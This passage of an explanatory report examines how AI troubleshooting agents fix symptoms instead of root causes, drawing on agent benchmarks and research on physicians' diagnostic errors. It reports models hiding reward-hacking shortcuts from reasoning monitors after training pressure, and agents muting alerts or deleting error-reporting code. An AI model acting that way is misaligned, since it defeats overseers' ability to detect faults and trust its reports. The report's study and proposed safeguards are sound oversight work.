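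For each case, the researchers also specified what an agent would have to observe to justify the answer. In one case, a service in Kubernetes looks for pods with a certain label, but its pods don't have that label, so no requests reach them. The agent has to see that

A: the service has no pods to send requests to,

B: the service requires a particular label,

C: the pods lack that label, or

D: the configuration shows B and C together.

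The evidence is complete if it includes A and either D or both B and C. An agent that sees only A and B may correctly guess a label mismatch, but its evidence is incomplete because it never looked at the pods' labels.

In an earlier version of the study, the best agent on the simpler application was right in 76% of cases, but its evidence was complete in only 38%. In the current version, the gap is smaller for most models.

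| Model | Right answer | Complete evidence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 78% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 73% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 72% | 64% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 39% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42% | 55% |

GPT-5 gave the right answer on incomplete evidence in 33.1% of cases, almost half of its right answers. Qwen3-14B collected all the necessary evidence but still gave a wrong answer in 21.7% of cases.

An agent that reaches the right answer on incomplete evidence may have taken a valid route the researchers had not thought of. To check, they read 100 such investigations. In 73, the agent had stopped at an error message or event that hinted at the fault, without tracing it to its source. In another 22, it had guessed between causes that its evidence could not distinguish. In the remaining five, it had taken a valid alternative route.

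In one case, response times in a product catalogue rose from about 2 milliseconds to 4,004. The agent correctly reported an artificial delay in the code but never opened the code, which contained a three-second pause. A benchmark that grades only the answer would give the agent full marks. In production, an overloaded processor could produce similar response times, and the agent would not have known which was the cause.

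The gap also depends on the software around the model. In a separate comparison, GLM-5.1 had complete evidence in 68% of cases with a simple agent loop and 83% when it ran inside Codex. Wang, Huang and colleagues tested only diagnosis, so their results don't measure how often an unsupported answer leads to a symptom fix.

### Reading the agent's reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning as they work, and a reviewer can search it for signs of a shortcut. Finding none is only weak evidence that the agent fixed the cause. An agent with a mistaken diagnosis has no deliberate shortcut to mention, and Baker and colleagues found that training can teach a model to leave such mentions out.

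In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, Cheng (2026) quotes newer figures from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report on its model. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, that put pressure on the written reasoning itself. Words related to cheating became 61% less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

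A reviewer who counted suspicious words would have concluded the model was improving. One who relied on the model to mention its shortcuts would have caught about 89% of them at the start of training and 64% at the end. In a comparable run where the reward did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often throughout, so training pressure on the reasoning probably caused the change. This was one small run, and the figures will differ for other models. But a company that buys an agent usually doesn't know how the developer trained it, so the company can't assume that the agent's reasoning is candid.

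Reviewers also disagree about whether a trial shows cheating. Fu and colleagues had four language models look for signs of cheating in the same 2,272 trials. Claude Opus 5 flagged 15% and GPT-6 Astra flagged 68%. Corrected for chance, agreement between pairs of models ranged from 0.12 to 0.67. The models agreed more on how to rank the trials by suspiciousness, so their scores may help a person decide which to read first.

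### Repeating the run

Five separate runs of an agent producing the same fix doesn't prove that the fix is correct, because an agent can fail the same task every time. Mehta ran four models five times each on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 submitted a patch in all 250 runs, and 44% of the patches passed the tests. On 19 of the 50 tasks, all five of its patches failed.

If every run had an independent 44% chance of success, all five would fail on about 5% of tasks (0.56⁵), or two or three of the 50. The runs are therefore far from independent, and whatever misleads the agent in one run usually misleads it in others.

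In one task, Astropy, a Python library for astronomy, was converting a certain kind of data without notifying the user, and the fix was to remove the conversion. In all five runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet kept the conversion and added a warning about future changes. GPT-5 misread the task in the same way.

Mehta argues that agents generally repeat the same wrong fix, citing the similarity between failed patches for the same task. For GPT-5, the average similarity was 0.85, compared with 0.53 for patches from different tasks. That baseline is too low, since patches for the same bug usually edit the same file and would look alike even if they contained different mistakes. Failed patches from tasks that the model sometimes solved would be a fairer baseline.

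Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes. Llama 4 failed all five runs on 33 tasks, including about 17 of the 19 tasks that GPT-5 failed in all five runs. Claude failed all five runs on only seven tasks. These are older models, but the problem could affect any agent whose runs all start from the same misleading bug report.

Disagreement between an agent's runs is more informative than agreement, since at least one of two incompatible explanations must be wrong or incomplete. Repeating the check rather than rerunning the agent also helps, particularly for intermittent faults. If a fault causes a failure in one trial out of ten, a service that still has the fault has a 35% chance of passing ten trials in a row (0.9¹⁰). It takes 29 clean trials to bring that chance below 5%.

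### How many symptom fixes get through

Suppose 20% of an agent's fixes are symptom fixes, and a check catches 70% of those but wrongly flags 5% of real repairs. Out of 1,000 fixes, 200 are symptom fixes, of which 60 pass. Of the 800 real repairs, 760 pass. So 60 of the 820 fixes that pass, or about 7%, are symptom fixes.

In general, if p is the share of symptom fixes before the check, c the share of them that the check catches, and f the share of repairs that it wrongly flags, then

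share after the check = p × (1 − c) / [p × (1 − c) + (1 − p) × (1 − f)]

| Symptom fixes before the check | Share of them caught | Repairs wrongly flagged | Symptom fixes among those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 70% | 5% | 7% |
| 20% | 38% | 5% | 14% |
| 50% | 70% | 5% | 24% |

The 38% in the second row (21 of 55) is an upper bound on what fuzzing caught in the Codex experiment. The third row shows that a check can work well for a good agent but be inadequate for a worse one, or for the same agent on harder incidents.

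The check also flags sound repairs. In the first example, they make up 40 of the 180 fixes it flags, so reviewers spend more than a fifth of their time on repairs that needed no review.

Adding a second check with the same accuracy would reduce the share from 7% to 2.4% if the two checks made their mistakes independently. If both missed the same symptom fixes, the second would not lower the share. For example, neither restarting the leaking service nor watching it for three minutes can reveal the leak. Comparing the alert settings and measuring memory growth would be a better pair. To measure how often two checks miss the same symptom fixes, researchers would have to run both on known symptom fixes.

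### A proposed experiment

Studies so far have not established why agents sometimes fix symptoms instead of causes. The experiment proposed below would vary three possible reasons at once.

Researchers would prepare pairs of faults with identical symptoms. In one pair, memory use rises by 50 MB an hour either because the program fails to release memory or because someone has removed a cache's size limit. Both faults produce the same alert and memory graph, but a list of the memory's contents distinguishes them. The first fault requires a change to the code and the second a change to a setting.

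In a third of the runs, the alert would include a distractor, the true but unrelated fact that traffic rose by 20% this week. In another third, the agent would get this fact later, when it first tries to change something, and could then reconsider. The rest would have no distractor. In half of all runs, the agent would have permission to mute the alert. That makes 12 combinations of fault, distractor and permission.

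Hidden checks would measure memory growth, inspect the code and the cache setting, and compare the alert settings with the originals. The researchers would also record what the agent read before its first change and grade its diagnosis separately. The controls would be the known repair, a known symptom fix, no action, and a healthy service with a false alert.

| Comparison | Possible result | What it would suggest |
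|---|---|---|
| Unreleased memory or unlimited cache | The agent takes the same action for both | It responds to the symptom and has not identified the cause |
| Early distractor or none | It reads less before its first change and makes more errors | Premature closure |
| Early distractor or none | It reads as much as before but makes more errors | It gives the distractor too much weight |
| Late distractor or none | It abandons a correct diagnosis | The distractor misleads it even after it has seen the evidence |
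| Muting allowed or forbidden | It repairs fewer faults when it can mute the alert | It takes a shortcut where it could have made a repair |

The comparison between early and late distractors follows the experiment with medical students, who read faster only after an early distractor. The last comparison helps show whether an agent跳 skipped a repair knowingly or because it couldn't find the fault, which is hard to tell from ordinary incidents. Permission to mute an alert doesn't make a fault harder to find, so missing knowledge can't explain a fall in repairs. If the agent also names the right fault on the ticket but only mutes the alert, it knowingly took a shortcut.

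The researchers would need about 200 runs in each group to reliably distinguish a symptom fix rate of 10% from one of 20%. With 50 runs for each of the 12 combinations, or 600 in total, they would have 200 for each distractor condition and 300 for each of the other groups. They should spread these runs over many pairs of faults. Running the memory pair 600 times would be cheaper, but Mehta's results show that an agent tends to repeat its mistakes on the same task, so the researchers would learn little about other faults.

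## Finding unrepaired faults after deployment

We can't tell from benchmarks how often deployed agents fix symptoms, because a company's own incidents may differ from those in any benchmark. Those incidents also have no planted fault to check the agent's fix against, and often the only account of the fault is the diagnosis the agent wrote before closing the ticket. A symptom fix that passes the checks before closure can stay hidden for a long time if it works well enough that users have no reason to complain, as with the daily restart of the leaking service.

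Physicians have a similar difficulty. An emergency physician who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear about it, especially if the patient later goes to a different hospital. Reviewing old records has limited value because the records of missed diagnoses often lack the findings that would reveal the mistake. *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)* (Liberman and Newman-Toker, 2018) describes a statistical alternative. Researchers count the patients who go home with a benign diagnosis and soon return with a serious disease, then compare this count with the number expected by chance.

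### Dizziness and stroke

Dizziness usually has a harmless cause, such as an inner ear disorder, but it can be the first sign of a stroke. After a minor stroke, the risk of a major one is high for about 30 days and levels off by day 90. If emergency departments mistake minor strokes for inner ear disorders, we would expect some of the patients they send home to return with a major stroke within weeks.

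The method works in two directions. A look-back study starts with patients who have the serious disease and checks what physicians told them shortly before. *Missed diagnosis of stroke in the emergency department* (Newman-Toker, Moy and colleagues, 2014) examined 187,188 stroke admissions in nine American states. In 12.7% of them, an emergency department had sent the patient home within the previous 30 days with a diagnosis unrelated to stroke. In 1.2% of all admissions, that diagnosis was benign dizziness or headache.

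The odds of an earlier visit for dizziness were 2.4 times what the researchers expected from emergency patients in general, and these visits clustered in the few days before the stroke. As a control, the researchers used visits for back or abdominal pain, which strokes rarely cause. Those visits were less common than expected and spread evenly over the 30 days.

The true share of missed strokes is probably between 1.2 and 12.7%, because many earlier visits had nothing to do with the stroke. Lin and colleagues estimated the number of unrelated visits by choosing random dates for similar patients and counting the emergency visits before those dates. A recent emergency discharge preceded 9.7% of stroke admissions and 4.0% of the random dates, a difference of 5.7 percentage points.

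A look-forward study starts with the symptom and counts what happens next. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Dizzy Stroke ED Specs* sets out the calculation for patients who leave an emergency department with a diagnosis of benign dizziness. Apart from small statistical corrections, it is

excess per 10,000 = 10,000 × (strokes in days 1–30 − strokes in days 91–360 ÷ 9) / discharges

The later period lasts 270 days, so dividing its stroke count by nine gives the usual number of strokes in 30 days for the same patients. If a hospital had 10,000 such discharges, with 27 strokes in the first 30 days and 81 in the later period, the usual number would be 81 ÷ 9 = 9 and the excess would be 27 − 9 = 18 strokes.

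That is close to the published average. *Measure Worksheet 3614*, from the National Quality Forum (NQF), which evaluates measures of American healthcare, gives a mean excess of 17.7 per 10,000 across 967 emergency departments and 383,017 Medicare patients. Hospitals' scores ranged from −29 to 165. The average hospital had only about 400 of these patients over three years, so a single stroke changed its score by about 25 points. NQF's reviewers questioned the measure's reliability and the assumption that strokes in the later period are unrelated to the first visit.

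Kerber, Sangha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cumulative Incidence of Stroke Disability and Mortality Following Emergency Department Discharge* that such figures can exaggerate the problem. Emergency departments in southern California sent home 77,315 patients after a visit for dizziness, and 94 of them had a stroke within 30 days. More than half of these strokes were in the front part of the brain, although the strokes that physicians worry about missing in dizzy patients are mostly at the back. Some patients probably had high blood pressure, which can cause dizziness and then a stroke a week later, so they had no stroke to find at the first visit.

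The dates of the 94 strokes allow a rough estimate of the excess. There were 58 in the first week and 26 in the last 16 days, or about 1.6 a day. If that was the normal rate, 49 of the 94 were expected and the excess was 45, or about 6 per 10,000 discharges. This estimate may be too low, since missed strokes can still have consequences in the third and fourth weeks.

Kerber and colleagues also object that look-back studies start from the people who had a stroke and leave out the many dizzy patients who never had one. They cite an estimate that physicians initially miss up to 40% of strokes that cause dizziness. That could be true even though few dizzy patients have a missed stroke. If memory leaks are rare, an agent could likewise miss 40% of them and still close 99% of its tickets correctly.

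### A proposal for incident records

Companies could apply the same method to their incident records. This is a proposal, not an established practice. Suppose an agent closes 1,000 incidents as "transient network error", a benign diagnosis because it implies that nothing needs repair. Within a week, 60 of them recur, meaning that the same service shows the same symptom again. Similar services have that symptom in 20 out of 1,000 ordinary weeks. The excess suggests that the agent closed about 4% of the incidents wrongly:

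(observed − expected) / closed = (60 − 20) / 1,000 = 4%

Chance alone could move the count of 60 recurrences by about 15 in either direction, so the plausible range for the excess over the expected rate is roughly 2.5 to 5.5% of closed incidents. With 100 closed incidents instead of 1,000, the same rates would give six recurrences where two were expected, which is too few to conclude much.

The look-back form would start from faults that engineers eventually confirmed. If they repaired 200 memory leaks last year, they could check how the agent had closed earlier incidents in the same services. The agent might have written "transient network error" in the week before 30 of the repairs, compared with the week before 10 of 200 random dates. The engineers would then know that the agent sometimes gives this label to incidents caused by leaks, and could use a look-forward count to find out how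 often.

Both forms need a control, like back pain in the stroke study. After a diagnosis of "transient network error", a service should be no more likely than usual to exceed its budget. If budget alerts also double, the services probably had more problems than usual that month, and the 40 extra recurrences are weaker evidence about the agent's diagnoses.

The expected number is harder to estimate for software failures than for strokes. Johns Hopkins Medicine can use the same patients' later months because the extra risk fades. A software fault may keep causing failures at the same rate until someone repairs it. The leaking service with a 4,000 MB memory limit still crashes every 70 hours in its twentieth week. If its later weeks set the expected number, that number would include crashes caused by the leak, and the excess would disappear. Using random dates from similar services, as in the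 study by Lin and colleagues, would avoid this.

The count will still miss many wrong closures. Liberman and Newman-Toker point out that fewer than a fifth of patients with a minor stroke have a major one within 90 days, so there are probably at least five missed diagnoses for every one that shows up as a later stroke. We have no such multiplier for software. If a daily restart always happens before the software would crash, no recurrence is counted, and a slow leak may take longer than a week to cause a crash.

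Not every wrong closure is a symptom fix. An agent that writes "transient network error" may have changed nothing before the symptom went away by itself. Some recurrences come from a new fault that produces the same symptom.

### Traffic, duplicates and difficult cases

The number of recurrences can change for reasons unrelated to the agent's work. During a big sale, an online shop's traffic may double, and its network errors may double too. If 20 recurrences are normal in a quiet week and 40 in a busy one, using a busy week as the baseline lowers the excess in the example from 40 to 20, and the estimate from 4% to 2%. The random dates should therefore come from equally busy weeks.

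One fault can open many tickets, which inflates the count of recurrences. If a faulty router disturbs 30 services, the agent may close 30 tickets, and when the router fails again there are 30 recurrences. Three quarters of the excess would then come from one mistake. Before counting, engineers should group tickets that likely share an origin. They should group them by the time and place of the alerts rather than by the agent's diagnoses, which they are testing.

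Recurrences can also appear in another team's records. In one study that Liberman and Newman-Toker cite, 37% of patients with a missed brain haemorrhage went to a different hospital the second time. Similarly, if the leaking service crashes and breaks the checkout page, the new ticket may go to the checkout team, and a count limited to the leaking service's tickets would miss it.

Comparing agents with people is especially difficult because people usually get the harder incidents. If both wrongly close 2% of easy incidents and 10% of hard ones, people will have a higher overall rate of wrong closures, even though they do as well as agents on incidents of the same difficulty.

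| | Easy incidents | Hard incidents | Closed wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 900 | 100 | 28 (2.8%) |
| Engineers | 200 | 800 | 84 (8.4%) |

The agent appears three times as reliable as the engineers, although they are equally good. A company could avoid this misleading comparison by randomly assigning some incidents to the agent or an engineer, at least where a mistake would do little harm.

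The agent's choice of label can also distort the recurrence rate. Liberman and Newman-Toker warn that hospitals could manipulate the count through the diagnosis codes they enter. Similarly, if an agent switched from writing "transient network error" to "cause unknown", the recurrence rate for the first label might fall without any extra repairs. Grouping incidents by the original alert would prevent this.

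### Warning signs in single tickets

An excess of 40 doesn't tell engineers which 40 tickets to reopen. For that they need signs in the individual records.

| Sign | What it may mean | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An alert rule changed shortly before or after closure | The alert is quiet because of the change | The old limit caused false alarms |
| The same program restarts repeatedly | Restarts keep clearing an error that the fault produces again | The team releases new versions often |
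| The ticket reopens, or a similar one appears | The fault is still there | A different fault has the same symptom |
| A temporary measure has no end date, or has outlived it | A mitigation has turned into a symptom fix | The repair is ready and waiting for a release |

The intervals between restarts can help identify the underlying fault. A program that crashes every 30 hours probably has something building up inside it, whereas network errors rarely occur at regular intervals. Temporary fixes are easiest to track if each one has an owner and an end date, and its ticket reopens automatically when that date passes.

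Hospitals search their records for similar signs, such as unexpected return visits. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* calls these searches electronic triggers. The triggers produce many false alarms. In *Epidemiology of diagnostic errors in pediatric emergency departments using electronic triggers*, three triggers flagged 2,937 records from five children's emergency departments. Reviewers dismissed 95% of them after a quick look and studied the other 151 in detail. They found a missed opportunity for a better diagnosis in 76, or 2.6% of all the flagged records.

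If tickets gave a similar yield, engineers would have to check about 39 to find one unrepaired fault. That may be worthwhile if most take only a minute to dismiss. Engineers could sensibly start with tickets that show two signs, such as repeated restarts and an edited alert.

### Permission to repair and permission to change monitoring

Most of these signs are useful only if the agent can't remove them, for instance by silencing an alert. Companies should therefore separate permission to repair a service from permission to change its monitoring. The agent could restart programs and correct settings by itself, but a person or an independent system would have to approve any change to alerts, logs or records of past incidents.

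An agent can accidentally disable a warning. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 failures in a personal assistant, built on language models, that runs about 40 scheduled jobs and sends the results to its user. In one case, the agent recorded a finished task in HEARTBEAT.md, a file that the surrounding software reserved for its own instructions. Because the file was no longer empty, the model began to answer every message with a code meaning that nothing needed attention. The software removed this code before sending each reply, so the user received no answers for 13 hours. Wu has since blocked the agent from writing to such files.

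Alerts also need to work when the system they monitor fails. The assistant's gateway, which carries its messages, was once down for nine hours. A quiet-hours setting silenced one alarm, another wrote a warning to a log without notifying anyone, and a restart script reported success without verifying it. Wu now requires alerts about gateway failures to use a route that doesn't depend on the gateway.

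A protected alert can still be useless. Wu found 67 automatic checks that had been running empty code for months and passing every time. Wu noticed the problem after deliberately breaking a rule to test a new check, which still passed. Engineers can test their alerts the same way, by causing a small, safe failure and seeing whether the alert fires.

Separate permissions can delay a repair, because the agent has to wait for approval when the alert limit itself is the fault. If it asks hundreds of times a week, the people who approve its requests may stop reading them, much as nurses stop responding to alarms. An agent with permission to edit code can also get around the restriction by deleting the line that reports an error, so reviewers should treat such an edit as a change to monitoring.

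Many agents need few permissions of either kind. Somarouthu reports that 96.9% of the tool calls by the Kiro team's agent only read information, and that the agent has read-only access to the team's cloud accounts.

### First-hand accounts

People who run agents on live systems can describe failures that no benchmark contains. Palcuie, the Anthropic engineer who finds Claude weak at telling causes from coincidences, points to a mistake that can easily go unnoticed after a ticket is closed. For example, errors might begin five minutes after a new release and stop when the agent withdraws it, but only because a burst of traffic ended at the same moment. The ticket then records the release as the cause, and the real fault remains in place when the next burst arrives. Because Anthropic sells Claude, Palcuie's criticism is more credible than praise would be, but it is one engineer's judgement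 and doesn't establish how often the mistake happens.

Somarouthu's account is more favourable. In one incident, an AI model seemed to be short of capacity everywhere. The agent matched each error to the part of the system that had handled the request and found that 96.5% came from two isolated groups of servers. This led to the discovery of a hidden bug in software that the service depends on. The agent traced the problem well beyond the symptom, through work that Somarouthu says no engineer would have done on a weekend night.

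The Kiro team also turns closed tickets into an archive, which the agent searches first in later investigations. This saves time when the archived diagnosis was right, but if it was wrong and the agent repeats it, the repetition could look like confirmation. Somarouthu says engineers made hundreds of corrections over thousands of completed runs, but these figures don't give an error rate, because engineers correct only the mistakes they notice. Amazon sells Kiro, and the team chose which incidents to describe.

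Wu's study gives the most detail on how failures stay hidden. The 22 failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days while the system's 4,286 tests and 827 automatic checks mostly kept passing. A person reading the assistant's messages noticed about 70% of the failures. In the longest one, the operating system was blocking a backup. It was also blocking some of the diagnostic tools, which returned nothing, and the investigation recorded the empty results as normal. A troubleshooting agent that reports "no errors found" may likewise have had no access to the errors.

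Wu attributes every recurrence in the study to a fix that dealt only with the immediate trigger. In one case, someone corrected a missing line in one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Wu runs the system with help from Claude, and writes that without a strict procedure, Claude quickly matches symptoms to plausible fixes. One problem went through five fixes but needed only a copy of a single file.

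This evidence comes from one system with one human operator, who designed it and classified its failures. Claude helped write the incident reports and drafted the paper. Wu included only failures that someone eventually noticed, so any that were still hidden are missing. The tests' detection rate is low partly because of this selection, since a failure that a test caught at once would not have counted as silent.

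Accounts like these can show that a kind of failure happens and how people discovered it, but not how common it is, because they don't report how many incidents the agent closed or how many more of those recurred than expected. Companies that use agents already have most of the records needed to work this out. An outside researcher should do the count, since a company that sells the agent has an interest in a low number.

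## What has reduced diagnostic error in physicians

Researchers have tried to prevent diagnostic errors by changing how physicians think about a case, what they know, or how many of them look at it. They have tested most of these interventions on written or simulated cases, usually with medical students or residents (qualified physicians in specialist training). *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* describes the broader research on physicians' thinking as mainly experimental or simulated. Most of the gains below were therefore not measured in real patients, for whom the effect could be larger or smaller.

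### Teaching physicians about their biases

A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes a physician stop and check for a particular bias. For example, a physician who finds one fracture on an X-ray always looks for a second, to counter search satisficing. Croskerry proposed teaching students these rules early.

*Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning* (Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues, 2014) tested whether teaching these strategies reduced bias among 191 students in an emergency medicine course. Of these, 145 attended a 90-minute seminar on search satisficing and availability bias, with practice cases, and 46 did not. The final exam, more than three weeks later, included six test cases.

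Two of the cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss, and 52% of the trained students and 48% of the others looked for it. In two more cases a common diagnosis was tempting but a rare one was correct, and 45% of each group found the rare one. The last two cases had only one diagnosis, yet 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others reported a second that didn't exist. Many students were evidently willing to keep looking but couldn't recognise what they saw. The researchers did not assign students to the groups at random, and the study was too small to reliably detect a difference smaller than 20 percentage points.

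*A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O'Sullivan and Schofield, 2019), a randomised trial, had a similar result. Half of the participants received a checklist called SLOW, which prompted them to ask whether they were sure, what was lacking, whether the opposite could be true and what the worst case would be. The checklist group solved an average of 2.8 of ten cases, compared with 3.1 in the control group. About three quarters of the volunteers dropped out or gave unusable answers, which weakens the result. In separate interviews, physicians who tried the checklist liked it and felt it made them more thoughtful, so users' approval seems a poor guide to whether such a tool works.

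There is at least one exception. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial by Jenkins in which mental health professionals who had learned about biases made fewer errors on written cases of possible bipolar disorder in children. The training focused on a single disorder, so it may also have taught them about the disorder itself.

Experts still disagree about debiasing training. Ginsburg (2025), in *Cognitive Errors and Debiasing*, a lecture for new residents, calls the research mixed but sees a tendency towards benefit. *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies* (2026) describes forcing strategies as promising against anchoring. Norman (2016), in *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning*, calls training in recognising biases ineffective, and he still saw little evidence for it in 2026. Part of the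 disagreement may come from what studies measure. Mamede, de Carvalho-Filho and colleagues (2020) report in *'Immunising' physicians against availability bias in diagnostic reasoning* that such courses have made physicians more aware of biases but have not changed error rates in any study that measured them.

### Telling physicians to slow down

In *The etiology of diagnostic errors* (2014), Norman, Sherbino and colleagues tested whether telling physicians to take more care reduces errors, as it should if errors come from thinking too fast. They told some second-year residents at three Canadian medical schools to be "careful, thorough, and reflective" and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30% more time on each case but was no more accurate.

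A larger, more recent dataset seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Reducing misdiagnoses and cognitive errors using virtual patients and automated feedback* (2026) covers 12,400 simulated cases that 1,066 medical students worked through. Students spent an average of 9.0 minutes on the patient's history in the cases they got right and 6.2 minutes in the cases they got wrong. For the physical examination, the averages were 5.1 and 3.7 minutes.

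But nobody told these students how long to take. Those who took longer may have been more motivated or known what to look for. The residents in the Canadian trial took longer because of an instruction, but it didn't suggest anything new to do with the extra time.

### Structured reflection

In structured reflection, the physician spends the extra time on specific steps. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes a method in which the physician reads the case, gives a first diagnosis, and then lists the findings that support it, those that count against it, and those that would be expected but are absent. The physician then does the same for other possible diagnoses and compares them.

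In the cirrhosis case from the experiment by Al Essa and colleagues, a student who first diagnosed recurrent prostate cancer would list the earlier operation as evidence for it and the spider-shaped blood vessels on the chest as evidence against it. The student would also list bone pain, which is common when prostate cancer spreads, as an absent finding.

In 2010, Silvia Mamede and colleagues tested whether going through cases again in a structured way helped residents who had recently seen similar-looking cases. It improved their accuracy, according to Reuters Health's *More seasoned doctors may make more diagnostic errors*, which also reports that second-year residents were more prone to availability bias than first-year residents.

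Early reviews were enthusiastic. Lambe, O'Reilly and Kelly (2016), in *Dual-process cognitive interventions to enhance diagnostic reasoning*, concluded that guided reflection and cognitive forcing consistently helped. *Interventions to improve diagnostic decision making*, which reviewed 44 studies from 2000 to 2016, put the average benefit of guided reflection at 0.38 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how much scores vary from person to person.)

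A later meta-analysis, *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting* (2022), found a smaller benefit. It covered reasoning tools in general and combined 29 experiments with 2,732 participants. After the researchers excluded three studies that had trained participants with the tool first, the average benefit was 0.20 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.29). On a test with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, 0.20 means 5 more correct answers in 100, and 0.38 means 9 or 10.

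Reflection can also fail to improve accuracy. Lambe, Hevey and Kelly (2018), in *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students*, randomly assigned 186 students to give their first impression of four written cases or to reflect on either two or six alternative diagnoses. Final diagnoses were right in 47% of cases without reflection, 42% with two alternatives and 41% with six. These differences could be due to chance.

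The students who reflected had the correct diagnosis on their list in about 70% of cases, so in many cases they thought of the right answer but chose another. Like the students in the seminar study, they seem to have had trouble telling a right diagnosis from a wrong one. Another explanation, suggested by Lambe and colleagues, is that students already reason slowly and so gain less from reflection than experienced physicians would.

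*Think Twice* examined which part of reflection matters by having 167 physicians diagnose difficult cases and then return to them. One group got no further instructions, while the others had to look for evidence supporting their diagnosis, contradicting it, or both. Overall accuracy rose from 0.22 to 0.26, and the groups did not differ significantly. Accuracy rose from 0.24 to 0.31 among physicians who looked only for supporting evidence, and from 0.22 to 0.26 among those who looked only for contrary evidence. Returning to the case may therefore matter more than looking for contrary evidence, the usual advice against confirmation bias.

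### Checklists

Some checklists remind physicians of steps, such as considering alternatives, while others list diagnoses that could explain a symptom. *Differential diagnosis checklists reduce diagnostic error differentially* (Kämmer, Schauber and colleagues, 2021) compared the two approaches in an experiment where 90 medical students diagnosed six simulated patients who were short of breath, choosing from 30 tests.

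A control group of students gave only a final diagnosis. A second group had to write down and rank every diagnosis they considered. A third group got the same instruction and a list of 17 possible causes, which contained the correct diagnosis for half of their cases.

| Help | Correct diagnoses | Minutes per case | Confidence (10 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 2:59 | 59 |
| Instruction to list and rank alternatives | 53% | 3:28 | 65 |
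| Instruction and a list with the correct diagnosis | 75% | 3:52 | 73 |
| Instruction and a list without it | 43% | 4:20 | 68 |

Only the list with the correct diagnosis made a significant difference to accuracy. The value of a checklist thus depends on how often it contains the right answer. If that share is q, these results imply an accuracy of

0.75 × q + 0.43 × (1 − q)

When q is above about 31%, this exceeds the 53% that students achieved with the instruction alone. A list of common causes should easily exceed that threshold for ordinary patients, but perhaps not for the unusual ones physicians are most likely to misdiagnose.

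Students given a list without the correct diagnosis were more confident than the control group and took 45% longer, but they were no more accurate. Kämmer and colleagues found no difference in the number or relevance of the tests that students ordered, so the lists changed which diagnoses students considered without much changing how they searched for evidence.

Other studies of checklists have had mixed results. *Strategies to reduce diagnostic errors*, a systematic review, cites two Canadian studies in which checklists improved diagnosis in cardiology and another in which a symptom checklist did no better than usual care. In *An Investigation of Diagnostic Accuracy and Confidence Associated with Diagnostic Checklists*, therapists with checklists diagnosed written cases of mental disorders more accurately and were less likely to see a disorder where there was none, but they also missed more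 real disorders.

### Teaching what separates similar diseases

Mamede and colleagues (2020) tried to protect physicians from bias by having them practise distinguishing between diagnoses, rather than by teaching them about bias. They gave 91 residents at eight Brazilian teaching hospitals a two-hour exercise on written cases of diseases that cause either chronic diarrhoea or jaundice. For each case, the residents compared the possible diagnoses and listed the findings that distinguish them. They then checked their answers against tables experts had completed.

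A week later, each resident read a case of either inflammatory bowel disease or viral hepatitis among several unrelated cases. They then diagnosed six new cases. Three looked like inflammatory bowel disease and three, which involved jaundice, looked like hepatitis, but all six had other causes. The three jaundice cases were likely to mislead residents who had just read about hepatitis.

Each resident had trained on one of the two groups of diseases, so each test case came from either the group they had studied or the other one. The table shows average accuracy, where 1 means fully correct.

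| | Had studied this group of diseases | Had studied the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Had just read a similar-looking case | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Had not | 0.41 | 0.36 |

Residents who had studied the relevant diseases did about equally well whether or not they had just read a misleading case (accuracy of 0.40 and 0.41). Among the others, accuracy was a third lower after a misleading case (0.24, compared with 0.36). The difference between the two groups was statistically significant after a misleading case but not without one. Studying the diseases clearly helped against the misleading case, but any general improvement in diagnosis was too small for this trial to confirm.

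A later experiment with 62 Dutch residents, *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias*, measured knowledge instead of teaching it, by giving residents two seconds to decide whether a finding was associated with a disease. Those who knew more of the distinguishing findings gave the misleading diagnosis in an average of 0.35 out of four cases, compared with 0.97 for those who knew fewer. These residents may also differ in other ways, but the randomised Brazilian trial makes it more likely that the knowledge itself protected them.

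This protection is narrow. Mamede and colleagues compare it to a vaccine, which works against one disease and may need repeating. A hospital would need two hours for each group of similar diseases. Nobody yet knows whether the effect lasts much longer than a week or carries over to real patients.

### Pooled diagnoses

Asking several physicians helps if they make different mistakes. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from a website where physicians and students submit ranked lists of diagnoses. The study combined these lists into group answers, and the people in a group never talked to one another. The first diagnosis on a person's list had a weight of 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on.

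Suppose three physicians see a breathless patient. The first lists pneumonia, a clot in the lungs and heart failure, in that order. The second lists heart failure and then a clot, and the third lists a clot and then pneumonia. The totals are

clot: 1/2 + 1/2 + 1 = 2

pneumonia: 1 + 1/2 = 1.5

heart failure: 1/3 + 1 = 1.33

The group's first choice is a clot, although only one of the three physicians had put it first.

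The correct diagnosis was among the top three for 62.5% of individuals, 75% of pairs and 85.6% of groups of nine, so more than half of the gain came from adding a second person. Pairs of non-specialists did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialist's own field (77.7% against 66.3%). The task was easier than choosing a treatment because an answer counted as correct if any of its top three diagnoses was right. When only the first choice counted, groups of nine were right in 70.3% of cases.

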